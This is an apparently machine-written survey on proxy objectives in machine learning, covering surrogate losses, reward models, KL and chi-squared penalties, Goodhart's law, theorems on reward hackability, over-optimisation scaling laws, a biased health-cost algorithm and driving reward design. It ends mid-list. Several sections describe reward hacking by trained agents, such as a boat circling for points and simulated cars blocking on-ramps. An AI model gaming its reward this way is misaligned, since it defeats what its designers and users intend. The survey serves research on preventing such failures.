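# Proxy objectives in machine learning: how they are chosen and whether people can read them

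## What a proxy objective is and why machine learning uses one

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that people optimise or track in place of the outcome they want. For example, a school that wants educated pupils tracks exam results. Machine learning relies on proxies more than schools do because training a model means adjusting it until some number improves. The outcomes people want from a model, such as a useful answer or careful driving, rarely come as numbers.

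### Training on an objective

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example, in its *Introduction* chapter, of a phone that has to recognise a spoken wake word such as "Alexa". A microphone collects roughly 44,000 samples a second, and nobody knows how to write a rule that decides from those samples whether the word was spoken. But people can hear the word, so they can label recordings. Engineers then write a flexible program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Once the parameters have fixed values, the program is called a model. Training repeatedly runs the model on some labelled recordings, measures how badly it does, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that it does better. This measure is called the loss, and the rule that computes it is the objective function. In the usual method, gradient descent, the computer works out how a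 small change to each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

Even when engineers simply want a model to make few mistakes, they train it on a proxy for the error rate, called a surrogate. A tiny change to one parameter usually changes none of the model's yes-or-no answers, so the error rate stays the same and gradient descent has no direction to follow. The surrogate is a smoother quantity, such as the probability the model gives to the right label. Engineers count the mistakes after training.

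That count is an evaluation metric, a number people use to judge a model after training. They compute it on recordings held out of training, since a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. But the engineers care about how the phone will do in customers' kitchens next year, and McGill University's course notes describe a held-out score like this one as "just another proxy" for true performance.

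### Stand-ins that work

Rudner and Toner (2021) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that many of the tasks on which machine learning has advanced furthest had a good-enough proxy that was easy to find. In image classification, for example, the designers want a model that classifies any picture correctly, but they train it to make few mistakes on a fixed collection of pictures labeled by humans. This works as long as the labels are right and new pictures resemble those in the collection.

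When the label itself is off, the same recipe fails. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired. The label meant "Amazon hired this person", while the goal was to find strong candidates. Engineers discovered after several months that the model gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". (Rudner and Toner add that it is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice.)

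Next-word prediction is the more surprising success, because few people want a next-word predictor for its own sake. During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, and the loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Predicting the word after "the capital of Peru is" requires knowing a fact, and predicting the last line of a proof requires some mathematics, so a model learns a good deal of knowledge and skill as its loss falls.

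*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, gives the company's own figures for loss on a test set of its code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability on the correct token rose from 37 percent to 47 percent from the first of these models to the last. That looks like a small change for such a large difference in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

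The proxy also misses some gains in ability. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly increases what it can do but, as Pachocki concedes, does not lower this loss. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to later stages of training.

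*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example that shows why those later stages exist. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was trained only to predict the next word, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and assorted fragments of web pages. That is a plausible continuation of internet text. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

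### Rewards and policies

Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an action or an answer, receives a score, and is trained to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the reward, the rule that assigns it is the reward function, and the model, seen as a rule for choosing actions or answers, is the policy. This method needs a way to score attempts, but nobody has to supply the correct answer in advance.

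Designers sometimes use a proxy even when they can measure exactly what they want. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe the common case in which the true measure of a task is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. A robot that starts out moving at random may never score a 1, and a long run of zeros doesn't show which movements were better. Designers therefore substitute a denser reward, a proxy that gives partial credit along the way. No formula exists for a good chatbot answer, so developers often use a reward model, a neural network trained on human or AI judgements. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

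Because developers do not fully trust such a signal, they commonly limit how far training can carry the policy. Their yardstick is KL divergence, a measure of how far a trained policy has moved from the one it started from. It is the average, over the trained policy's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. A policy that used to pick between two answers evenly and now picks one of them 90 percent of the time has moved by about 0.37; a policy that has not changed has moved by 0. A statistical review that shares Lambert's title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives the usual objective as expected reward minus a penalty on this distance:

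$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy it started from. A larger $\tau$ keeps the two policies closer together. The penalty limits how far the policy can move to increase the reward, but it doesn't correct a faulty reward.

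### Three levels of specification

Separating what the designers wanted, what they wrote down and what they got helps show where a proxy has gone wrong. Rudner and Toner call these the ideal, design and revealed specifications, and use the example of a robot that has to move a mug. DeepMind researchers had used the same terms earlier, in a post that Analytics India Magazine summarised.

The ideal specification is the full description of what the designers want. Here, the mug must get from one place to another within a certain time, and nothing may break. Designers usually do not write this description down in full, and for most tasks they could not.

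The design specification is the proxy, the objective that designers put into the system. Rudner and Toner suggest an expression that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. With invented numbers, the robot could earn 10 points if the mug ends up on its mark, and lose 1 point for every second it takes and 5 points if its arm comes close to another object.

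The revealed specification is the objective that the trained system's behaviour suggests. Suppose the robot can either carry the mug over and set it down, which takes six seconds and earns 4 points, or swing it above the mark and let go, which takes two seconds and earns 8 points whether or not the mug cracks. Training on this score favours the drop. Someone who watched the robot without knowing its reward would conclude that its objective was fast delivery and that breaking the mug did not count. This matches the design specification, which protects every object in the room except the mug.

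In this case the mismatch is between the ideal and the design, but there can also be one between the design and the behaviour. Rudner and Toner observe that systems have trouble learning even simple objectives when success takes a long series of decisions, and that a deployed system may meet situations its designer never foresaw. For example, a robot trained only with heavy mugs might knock over a paper cup even if its reward were flawless. Fixing this would require different training, and rewriting the reward would not help. People can't always tell from behaviour alone which mismatch caused a failure, which is one reason to want a proxy they can inspect.

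### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. "Any observed statistical regularity", he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." A better-known version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized in 1997, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The 1975 wording is more useful for machine learning because it concerns a link between two quantities that held in the cases people had observed, and because it describes a tendency, so some links may survive the pressure.

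In a trained system, the proxy stands in for the true reward, which is the score the ideal specification would give if anyone could compute it. Designers pick a proxy because it rises with the true reward across the behaviour they have seen or can imagine. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour scores highest on the proxy, including behaviour nobody has seen. Past some point, the true reward may stop rising while the proxy keeps rising, and training beyond that point is called over-optimisation.

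The best-known illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the agent stayed in an isolated lagoon, turning in a wide circle and repeatedly knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

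This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what the designers want. It is also called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that the learning algorithm has done its job in such cases. In the lagoon example, the algorithm succeeded in finding high-scoring behaviour, and the fault was in the reward.

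A weaker algorithm might never have found the lagoon, and would have gone around the course roughly as intended. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve. A proxy's good record with an older model is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe to use with a newer one.

### How a proxy is chosen and whether people can read it

Anyone choosing or judging a proxy needs to know how it was produced. A person may write it from their own understanding of the task, as with the mug. An analyst may use statistics to select the quick metric that best predicted a slow outcome in past experiments. A model may learn it from people's judgements, or a program may generate and test many candidates and keep the best. These methods are often combined. A rubric, for instance, is a list of weighted written criteria that either people or a model may draft.

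A proxy is readable to the extent that a person can state which features raise the score, use that to predict the score of a new case, and change one part without changing the rest. These abilities need to be tested, since a designer can feel they have understood a proxy without having them. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside models, has moved towards similar tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of that field, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the share of correct predictions people make with it minus the share they make without it. If people are right 60 percent of the time about which of two answers will score higher, and 75 percent of the time when they have the explanation, its usefulness is 0.15. The review defines a parallel measure for how often people manage to fix an error, and another for whether different people interpret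 the same explanation the same way.

A person can easily work out the mug score's 4 points and 8 points from the rule, and can add a penalty for breakage without changing the rest. Suppose instead that a search program had tried thousands of candidate rewards and returned ten lines of code with terms for time, position, clearance and the speed at which the mug lands. A person could read those terms as easily as if a colleague had written them, even though no person chose them. By contrast, an engineer may carefully choose a reward model with billions of parameters because it did well in published comparisons, and still not know whether it tends to score long answers higher than short ones. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), people typically treat reward models as black boxes that give scores or critiques without an explanation a human could follow.

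| How the proxy is chosen | A readable case | An opaque case |
|---|---|---|
| By a person | Points for hitting targets | A reward model picked from a leaderboard |
| By statistics | A weighted sum of three named metrics | A neural network's forecast of next year's outcome |
| From judgements | Weights on ten named preferences | A reward model trained on raw comparisons |
| By search | Ten lines of code | A network whose parameters the search tuned |

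The readable case in the third row resembles a real one. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes an automated pipeline in which a language model writes reasons for choosing each of two options, then condenses them into a short list of named dimensions, such as "Public" to "Private" for moral dilemmas or "Non-floral" to "Floral" for wines. The pipeline then links each name to a direction in a preference model's numerical representation of the options, so that a person can see and edit a labelled weight.

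The labels leave out most of the variation between options. The named dimensions covered roughly 14 to 17 percent of it for dilemmas, films and wines, and only 6 percent for chatbot answers. How much this matters depends on whether the remaining differences drive people's choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that in many everyday domains they mostly do not.

People can understand a proxy objective and still fail to predict what training on it will produce. The CoastRunners score was about as readable as a proxy can be, since hitting targets gave points and finishing the race did not. Anyone at OpenAI who was shown a video of the boat circling in the lagoon could have predicted a high score. But the researchers had not predicted that training would lead the boat to circle there, and to do so they would have needed to know the course as well as the scoring rule.

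## How closely a proxy must track the goal

Because nobody can write down the true reward, researchers can't require a proxy to equal it and have instead tried to prove how close it must be. Their answers range from almost identical to positively correlated, as long as training doesn't move the policy far in the latter case. Much of the difference comes from how much optimisation they assume.

### Leaving out something people value

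In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied proxies that omit some of the things people value. In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each one. A shared limit, such as a budget or the hours in a day, prevents all the attributes from rising together. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and a robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

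Suppose two attributes, $x_1$ and $x_2$, share 10 units of a resource. Let the true utility be $U = \ln x_1 + \ln x_2$, so each extra unit of either attribute adds less utility than the last. The proxy is $x_1$ alone.

| $x_1$ (the proxy) | $x_2$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

A robot that starts at (1, 9) raises utility on its way to (5, 5). After that, every increase in the proxy lowers utility, which falls without bound as $x_2$ approaches zero. In the last step of the table, the proxy rises by 0.09 and utility drops by 2.29.

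Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for any proxy that rises with the attributes it counts and omits at least one other, whichever attributes the designer picked and whatever algorithm the robot uses. Name any level of utility, and full optimisation will eventually end up below it. The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- Going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set.) Diminishing returns are a common reason. If utility were simply $x_1 + x_2$, the robot could move all 10 units into $x_1$ and nobody would lose anything.
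- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to do the damage. If a law kept $x_2$ at 1 or more, the robot would stop at (9, 1), and utility would still be 2.20.
- The proxy must stay the same throughout, and the robot must optimise it all the way.

Their own example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then drops below its starting point. The same thing happens with every other pair of attributes, so a different pair would not have solved the problem.

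If the assumptions are relaxed so that the robot can leave the omitted attributes exactly as it found them, every gain in a suitably written proxy is a real gain. But it is hard to build a robot that leaves a large and partly unknown set of attributes unchanged.

A designer can also revise the proxy as the world changes. This works if the robot changes things slowly and wastes nothing, because the designer can then always reward whatever matters most at the time. At (2, 8), a little more $x_1$ is worth four times as much as a little more $x_2$, so $x_1$ is the right proxy. At (5, 5) they are worth the same, and the designer should stop the robot. If the robot might be wasteful, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because it could destroy a lot of $x_2$ for a tiny gain in $x_1$ before anyone reacted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining revision with protection of the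 omitted attributes leads to the best possible state, but this requires the assumptions behind both methods, which are hard to meet.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a proxy must carry if a very capable agent will optimise it fully. The bound grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as the agent becomes less likely to be able to bring about any particular outcome. In their simplest case, the bound is about 2.3 million bits (less than 300 kilobytes) if 1 percent of outcomes are safe, the agent has to be safe half the time, and any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. They argue that the real requirement is vastly larger, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent.

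That estimate depends heavily on the theorem's assumption that learning one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other outcome, or nothing beyond a small cluster of similar ones. Human values have more structure than that, so a proxy that generalises well might need much less information.

### Never reversing a comparison

A designer might instead ask that the proxy never rank two policies the wrong way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, raises the expected proxy and lowers the expected true reward:

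$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to policies that differ in true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no plan that cleans fewer rooms scores higher than one that cleans more.

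A small change in what the owner values can make a proxy hackable. Giving one point per room is safe if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, but hackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together but earns fewer points.

These results hold for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't, but they change if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, and another tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. If every room is worth 1 point to the owner, the kitchen policy earns 1 point and the coin-toss policy earns 0.5 on average. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom gives them 0 and 0.5, so it now fails because it ranks the two policies in the opposite order from the owner.

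This happens in general because expected reward is a weighted sum. The policy determines how often the robot takes each action in each state, and the reward function supplies the weights. If two sets of weights don't rank all policies identically, and neither ranks them all as equal, then some small shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. When a policy can use any probabilities, this shift is always possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The same is true for only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because their probabilities can still shift a little in any direction.

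If the policies come from a finite list, such as all the deterministic ones, every true reward has a useful proxy that treats as equal some policies the true reward ranks differently, but never reverses a ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the requirement, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on a single line. On a line, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, rank them in the opposite order or treat them all as equal. The theorem only establishes that a suitable proxy exists, and its proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have.

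Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They suggest using such a reward to help learn a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment, rather than treating the reward as a specification to optimise.

They also concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". A proxy fails if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. Even harmless reversals count. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward, but training is very unlikely to produce one. The errors that matter are those that affect the course of training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how a bad answer that scores above the best one can lead to reward hacking, while a bad answer with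 a middling score can stall training near it.

### Comparing with a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that almost no realistic proxy could meet the standard of Skalse and colleagues. They require only that the proxy correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, because designers pick proxies to suit familiar behaviour. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

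One of their test cases is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward rises as commutes get shorter, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But training on average speed led the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so a designer who checked the correlation on ordinary driving would have found nothing wrong.

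The new definition comes with a guarantee. Write $\rho$ for the correlation, and measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the trained policy's visits to states and actions have moved from those of the reference policy. To see where this comes from, split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated part. The further the policy moves, the more of its score could come from the unrelated part, and the square root is the most that part could contribute. With a correlation of 0.8, a $\chi^2$ of 4 and a proxy gain of 1.5, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375. With a proxy gain of only 1, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may have got worse.

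Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty, $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. They set $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. A correlation of $\rho = 0.8$ gives $\lambda = 0.6\,\sigma$, and even a correlation of 0.99 gives $0.14\,\sigma$.

The usual KL penalty in language-model training compares only the two policies' actions, while this penalty also compares the situations they reach. The difference matters when small changes in action add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

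The $\chi^2$ penalty also grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy makes a rare behaviour common. If a behaviour goes from 1 percent of cases to half of them, the KL divergence is about 1.6 and $\chi^2$ is about 24. If it starts at 0.1 percent instead, the figures are about 2.8 and 249.

The table gives the true reward for four of their environments. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

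| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

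Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than the reference policy, even though every proxy had passed the correlation test. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, all four policies improved on the reference policy, although the pandemic policy achieved only about a ninth of the possible improvement. These figures use the penalty strength that worked best for each method. A designer who can't see the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

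The formula gives one way to set $\lambda$, but it requires the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which the designer can only estimate from a sample of trusted judgements. The guarantee also no longer holds if the trained policy does anything that the reference policy never does. Even when it holds, it doesn't ensure any improvement, since keeping the reference policy is the most reliable way to avoid doing worse than it.

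Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak in the worst case. Their method still needs the designer to supply the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, but it trains the policy against the least favourable true reward with that correlation. This gives a tighter bound, 0.41 instead of 0.375 in the example above, and their policies had better worst-case results in five simulated environments. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the least favourable one is a short list of weights, so the designer can see which flaw in the proxy would do the most damage.

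### The rise and fall of the true reward

People can also measure how far a proxy can be optimised before it stops tracking the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

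One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy produces $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This moves the answers away from the original policy by a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ is the initial rate of improvement and $b$ determines how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to about 147 answers per prompt. By $d = 3$, or about 22,000 answers, a quarter of the gain has gone. At $d = 4$, or about 24 million answers, nothing is left of it. The proxy score rises throughout.

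Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. For reinforcement learning they found a similar curve, $R = d\,(a - b \ln d)$. But reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that is right for one method can be quite wrong for the other. Larger proxy reward models and more training data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance.

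Suppose a proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. On average, optimising it would raise the true reward by less than the proxy score, but never lower it. If the reward and the noise had equal variance, the true reward would rise by half as much as the proxy score. The gold score fell, so the proxies must also have had other kinds of error. Gao and colleagues mainly blame errors that appear as answers move away from the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model that learns this will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

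A model supplied the gold score, so these curves don't measure any gap between that model's judgements and what people want. They also come from GPT-3-era models, which Gao and colleagues warn were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Written criteria don't prevent the pattern either. In a medical test in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent and then declined while the proxy score rose to 72 percent.

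Some imperfect proxies behave differently. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks outputs correctly, so best-of-n sampling does no harm. Depending on where a proxy's errors lie, the true reward can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### Limiting the optimisation

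If the true reward peaks and then declines, the obvious remedy is to stop near the peak, and a KL penalty is one way to do this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping. The policy settled closer to where it started, but its gold score was no better than that of an unpenalized policy at the same distance. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

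A KL penalty can also fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it works if very large errors in the reward are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), but that with heavy-tailed errors some policies get unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original model. Suppose one nonsensical answer mistakenly scores a million. If the policy raises the probability of that answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 1,000, while the KL divergence is less than 0.01. The quality of the other 99.9 percent of answers doesn't change. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, but Kwa and colleagues see no reason to expect this of every future reward.

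The right limit also depends on how much the designer knows about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Raising $K$ much beyond $\ln M$ therefore brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Extra data raises this ceiling very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, takes $\ln M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, so five hundred times as much data justifies about twice the KL divergence.

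Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. With noise-free labels, the predicted dependence on $M$ accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, although for the smallest proxy a curve in $\ln M$ fitted about as well as one in $\sqrt{\ln M}$. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences, or by training a policy instead of selecting among sampled answers.

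Marklund and colleagues' result about full optimisation is bleak, but they also prove that, under mild conditions, a proxy with only a little information about the true reward can improve on uninformed behaviour if the optimisation is weak enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof establishes that a suitable strength of optimisation exists, but finding it in practice requires measurement.

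### What to ask of a proxy

A high correlation with the goal on ordinary data is a reason to try a proxy, but it doesn't justify training on that proxy without limit. A low average error on held-out comparisons doesn't either, since those comparisons also come from ordinary behaviour. A more relevant test is to optimise a little, collect the answers or actions that now score highest on the proxy, and have people or a reference judge (a stronger grader kept out of training) score them. Repeating this with stronger optimisation shows how the judged scores change as the proxy score rises. For best-of-n sampling, the test requires no training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure for tuning the amount of selection that beat standard best-of-n in its experiments.

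The amount of optimisation is therefore part of the design specification, along with the starting policy and the training method. "Keep the best of 16 answers according to this reward model" and "train on this reward model until its score stops rising" are different specifications, even though the reward model is the same. The more cautious first option may also give up little of the possible gain. On the curve with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, choosing among 16 answers achieves about 90 percent of the largest gain possible with the proxy.

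## Choosing a proxy by hand

Designers who write a proxy by hand have to turn a rough idea of success into something a computer can calculate. For a self-driving taxi, the work might go like this:

1. Name the outcome. Passengers should get where they want to go, safely and at a reasonable price.
2. List what matters to that outcome. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car.
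3. Find a way to measure each item.
4. Set weights, which fix how much of one item is worth giving up for another.
5. Test the result on cases whose ranking people already know. A completed trip should score higher than a crash, for example.
6. Train the policy.

Even progress is hard to measure well. The share of the route covered, an obvious measure, gives the same average score to a taxi that always drops people off halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer to use the second taxi.

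Weights are hard to choose because the items come in different units, such as fines, minutes and frightened passengers. Designers usually multiply each measurement by a chosen number and add up the results, as Facebook's engineers did to rank posts in its feed. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money where possible. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60.

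### Predicting cost in place of illness

For a model that makes predictions, the main choice is the label, the quantity it learns to predict. US health systems use commercial algorithms to pick patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so the algorithm should find the patients who need help most. Medical need is hard to reduce to one number, and one widely used algorithm instead predicted future health care costs, which are generally higher for sicker people.

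In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared this algorithm's risk scores with signs of illness in patients' records. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at an academic hospital. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

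The cause was unequal access to care, so health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one will receive $8,000 of care next year and the other $5,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the first person higher. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the models predicted costs equally well for both groups. Checking the algorithm's predictions against actual costs would therefore not have revealed the problem.

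Obermeyer and colleagues also developed a version of the algorithm whose label measured medical need more directly. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes this version as much fairer and more accurate, but cautions that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one medical center.

Later work has turned the case into a routine check for designers. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also warns about the choice of inputs. Sinusitis and colon cancer screening are irrelevant to strokes, but they helped to predict strokes in one study because both are common among people who use a lot of health care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the cost algorithm to examine which inputs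 to use when the label is a proxy.

Designers may be able to compare labels before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels, and its method could identify the least biased one with data from only 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data.

### Checking a driving reward

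Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten of them closely, often with help from the people who wrote them. They propose eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function.

| Check | A fault it could find in a driving reward |
|---|---|
| Does a term reward a method instead of an outcome? | The car loses points for every lane change |
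| Do people and the reward rank clear cases the same way? | A crash scores higher than staying parked |
| How much risk does the reward accept? | Driving scores higher than parking even if the car often crashes |
| Do trained policies find loopholes? | The car circles to collect points for progress again and again |
| Is an outcome missing? | Harsh braking costs nothing |
| Does one outcome count twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover damage to the car |
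| Did the designers tune the reward by watching what agents learned? | The weights suit only one learning algorithm |
| Have the designers described the whole task? | Nobody else can tell when a drive ends |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while one that fails any of the others needs a closer look.

Checking the ranking of clear cases takes only arithmetic. In the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, the car earned 1 point for each meter of progress and lost 0.00002 points for a collision that destroyed it. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometer route would score 501, while a parked car would score 0. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten papers, and in seven the crash scored higher. (One of the seven concerned a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

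The check on risk looks for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. One of the two rewards that passed the ranking check was for a car crossing an intersection. It gave 1 point for getting across, took away 10 for a collision, and took away 0.01 for every fifth of a second. The possible results, assuming that a successful crossing takes four seconds, are:

- a successful crossing: $1 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.8$
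- staying parked until the 20-second limit: $-100 \times 0.01 = -1$
- a crash halfway across: $-10 - 10 \times 0.01 = -10.1$

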